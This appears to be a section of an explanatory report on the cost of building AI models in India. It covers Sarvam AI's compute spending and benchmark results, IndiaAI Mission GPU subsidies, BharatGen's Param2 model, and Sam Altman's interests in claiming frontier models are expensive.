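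The two main training runs needed only 4–10% of those hours, depending on how efficiently Sarvam used its chips. The rest presumably went to experiments, reinforcement learning, artificial training data and other models, and some hours may have gone unused. OpenAI's spending is split similarly. Ten million dollars would have covered little more than a third of Sarvam's computing bill, before any salaries, even though it might seem enough to pay for both models several times over, judging by their size alone.

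The results depend a lot on who did the testing. Sarvam AI reported the first four rows of the table, and Artificial Analysis reported the last two. GLM-4.5-Air, from China, and gpt-oss-120B, from OpenAI, are open-weight models of about the same size as Sarvam 105B.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
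| Tau2 (multistep tasks with tools) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 18 | 23 | 33 |
| TerminalBench Hard (command-line work) | 1.5 | 20.5 | not given |

Sarvam 105B beats GLM-4.5-Air on 13 of the 14 benchmarks in Sarvam's comparison but scores lower on the independent index. Sarvam may have chosen benchmarks that suit its model, or tuned the model to them. The model is clearly weak at programming in both sets of results. Artificial Analysis also found that both Sarvam models often gave false answers to factual questions when they should have declined to answer. But it scored Sarvam 105B above GLM-4.5-Air on agentic work, which supports Sarvam's good result on Tau2.

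Sarvam's case is strongest in Indian languages. It wrote 110 prompts in English, translated them into 22 languages, and had Google's Gemini 3 compare its models' answers with competitors' answers. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average, and 84% in science, mathematics and programming. These percentages are less convincing than the Artificial Analysis scores because Sarvam designed the test and a language model judged the answers. Translated English prompts may also differ from what Indians actually ask. But Sarvam's models need fewer tokens per word in Indian languages than other open models do, which lowers the cost of an answer.

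Sarvam doesn't claim to have reached the frontier. It compared its larger model with previous-generation systems such as OpenAI's o4-mini, and acknowledged that other developers train their newest models with much larger clusters and budgets. That acknowledgment is close to Altman's premise about cost, even though Sarvam has good reason to dispute it.

In November 2026, Sarvam released an upgraded version. *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* (Kanchwala) reports that the company rates it on a par with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and charges ₹25 (about 28 cents) per million output tokens. Flash-Lite is one of Google's small, cheap models, so Sarvam's model is good value but still some way from the frontier. Sarvam has also announced plans to build a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch.

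### What subsidised chips cost

The Indian government pays for much of this work through the IndiaAI Mission, a programme the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.2 billion. The mission mostly signs up private cloud companies and subsidises developers who rent GPUs from them, rather than buying chips itself. The Press Information Bureau advertises more than 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 (74 cents) an hour.

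That price is an average over many kinds of chip, and training a large model requires the expensive kinds. The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, told parliament in July 2025 that an H100 cost ₹92 an hour, which matches the ₹153 bid after a 40% subsidy. At ₹92, or a little over a dollar, $10 million buys 9.6 million hours, enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, two-thirds of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023.

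For some developers the chips may cost nothing. Early reports gave Sarvam's subsidy as ₹98.68 crore, 40% of its bill, but the government now puts it at ₹246.72 crore, the whole bill. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government decided to cover all the computing costs of companies building foundation models, which probably explains the difference. Other AI projects still get 40%. In return for its support, the government may receive 1–2% of Sarvam, according to press reports cited by veda.ng.

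A subsidy reduces what a company spends on a model, but not the total cost to the country. If a startup spends $10 million of its own money and the government adds $28 million of computing, the model costs $38 million. So if an Indian company built a frontier model this way with $10 million of private money, it wouldn't refute Altman's claim.

Vaishnaw made a more ambitious argument when he met Altman in February 2025. According to TelecomTalk, he pointed out that India had sent a mission to the Moon for a fraction of what other countries spent, and asked why it couldn't do the same with a model. India's lower engineering salaries would help, but chips are a bigger expense than staff in most estimates for frontier models, and India buys them on the world market. India's best hope of building a frontier model cheaply is to find methods that need less computation, as DeepSeek did.

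India doesn't have enough chips to repeat the largest runs. If all 38,000 GPUs were H100s and worked on nothing else, they would need more than a year to match Grok 4's training. Many of them also seem to be idle. The Economic Times reported that providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, of which the mission had assigned 12,638 and users were running 7,418. Funding has also been slow to arrive. By 9 February 2026, a week before the summit, the agency running the mission had received ₹401 crore, less than 4% of the approved total.

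### BharatGen

The largest award went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the engineering university IIT Bombay. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build* puts it at ₹988 crore ($112 million). That was about two-thirds of the ₹1,500 crore the government allocated in that round, according to Business Today (2025).

The consortium's main model so far is Param2, which covers English and 22 Indian languages. BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them used for each token, trained on about 22 trillion tokens. That training takes roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost less than half a million dollars in chip rental. The award covers much more than this one model, so it would be unfair to divide one figure by the other, but the gap between them confirms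 that a small model's final training run is a very small part of a national programme's cost.

Param2 can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, compared with 128,000 for Sarvam 105B. BharatGen presents it as a reasoning model, but a chain of reasoning as long as the ones o1 wrote for hard problems wouldn't fit. Kashmir Life's *IndiaAI Mission* credits it with strong capabilities in programming, reasoning and mathematics, without giving scores. The much smaller Param-1, with 2.9 billion parameters, scored 46.2% in English and 34.6% in Hindi on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge where guessing would get 25%. Sarvam 105B scored 90.6% in English. Param-1 was built for India, so its much lower score in Hindi shows how hard it is to make up for a shortage of Hindi text.

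Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (August 2026) counted two Indian models among the 257 available to customers worldwide, and called the Indian ones the cheapest and the weakest. Three months later, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs models on chips in India. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, reports that six of the service's eight models were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's own, which upset many Indians who had seen the company as the country's answer to foreign AI. Critics also objected to public money paying for chips that mostly run Chinese models.

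Bordoloi defends the decision as a way for Sarvam to earn money while it works on better models, and argues that India should use AI rather than try to copy OpenAI or DeepSeek, because that race is too expensive and too fast for a newcomer. The catalogue is good evidence for part of Altman's claim, because even with government support well above $10 million, Sarvam found it worthwhile to sell other companies' models alongside its own.

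### Altman's interest in the answer

OpenAI benefits if potential rivals believe they can't compete, particularly in India. On 18 February 2026, two days before Altman repeated his claim in New Delhi, the company launched OpenAI for India with the Tata Group, one of the country's largest conglomerates (OpenAI, 2026). An Indian company that gives up on building its own model is a likely customer. High costs also help Altman explain to investors why OpenAI needs so much money.

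This is a good reason not to take his word for it, but it doesn't show that he is wrong, because the evidence on cost comes from other companies. DeepSeek published its own figures and said what they left out. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending to investors. Sarvam, which would gain a lot from proving Altman wrong, attributes the newest models to bigger budgets. Altman's interests are also mixed, since he needs goodwill in India, and he conceded there that a well-funded Indian company could build a frontier model.

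Other people in the argument have interests too. Vaishnaw had a billion-dollar programme to defend. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that complete technological self-containment was unrealistic and that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology, according to Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026). The magazine, which IIT Madras publishes, drily adds that this meant American technology.

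Altman's interest in OpenAI's success is more relevant to which question he chose to answer in 2023 than to whether his answer was right. The small team that Rajan Anandan asked about could have used $10 million to adapt an open-weight model to a dozen Indian languages, or to build a document reader that beat Google's on one test, but OpenAI had less to gain from Altman pointing that out.
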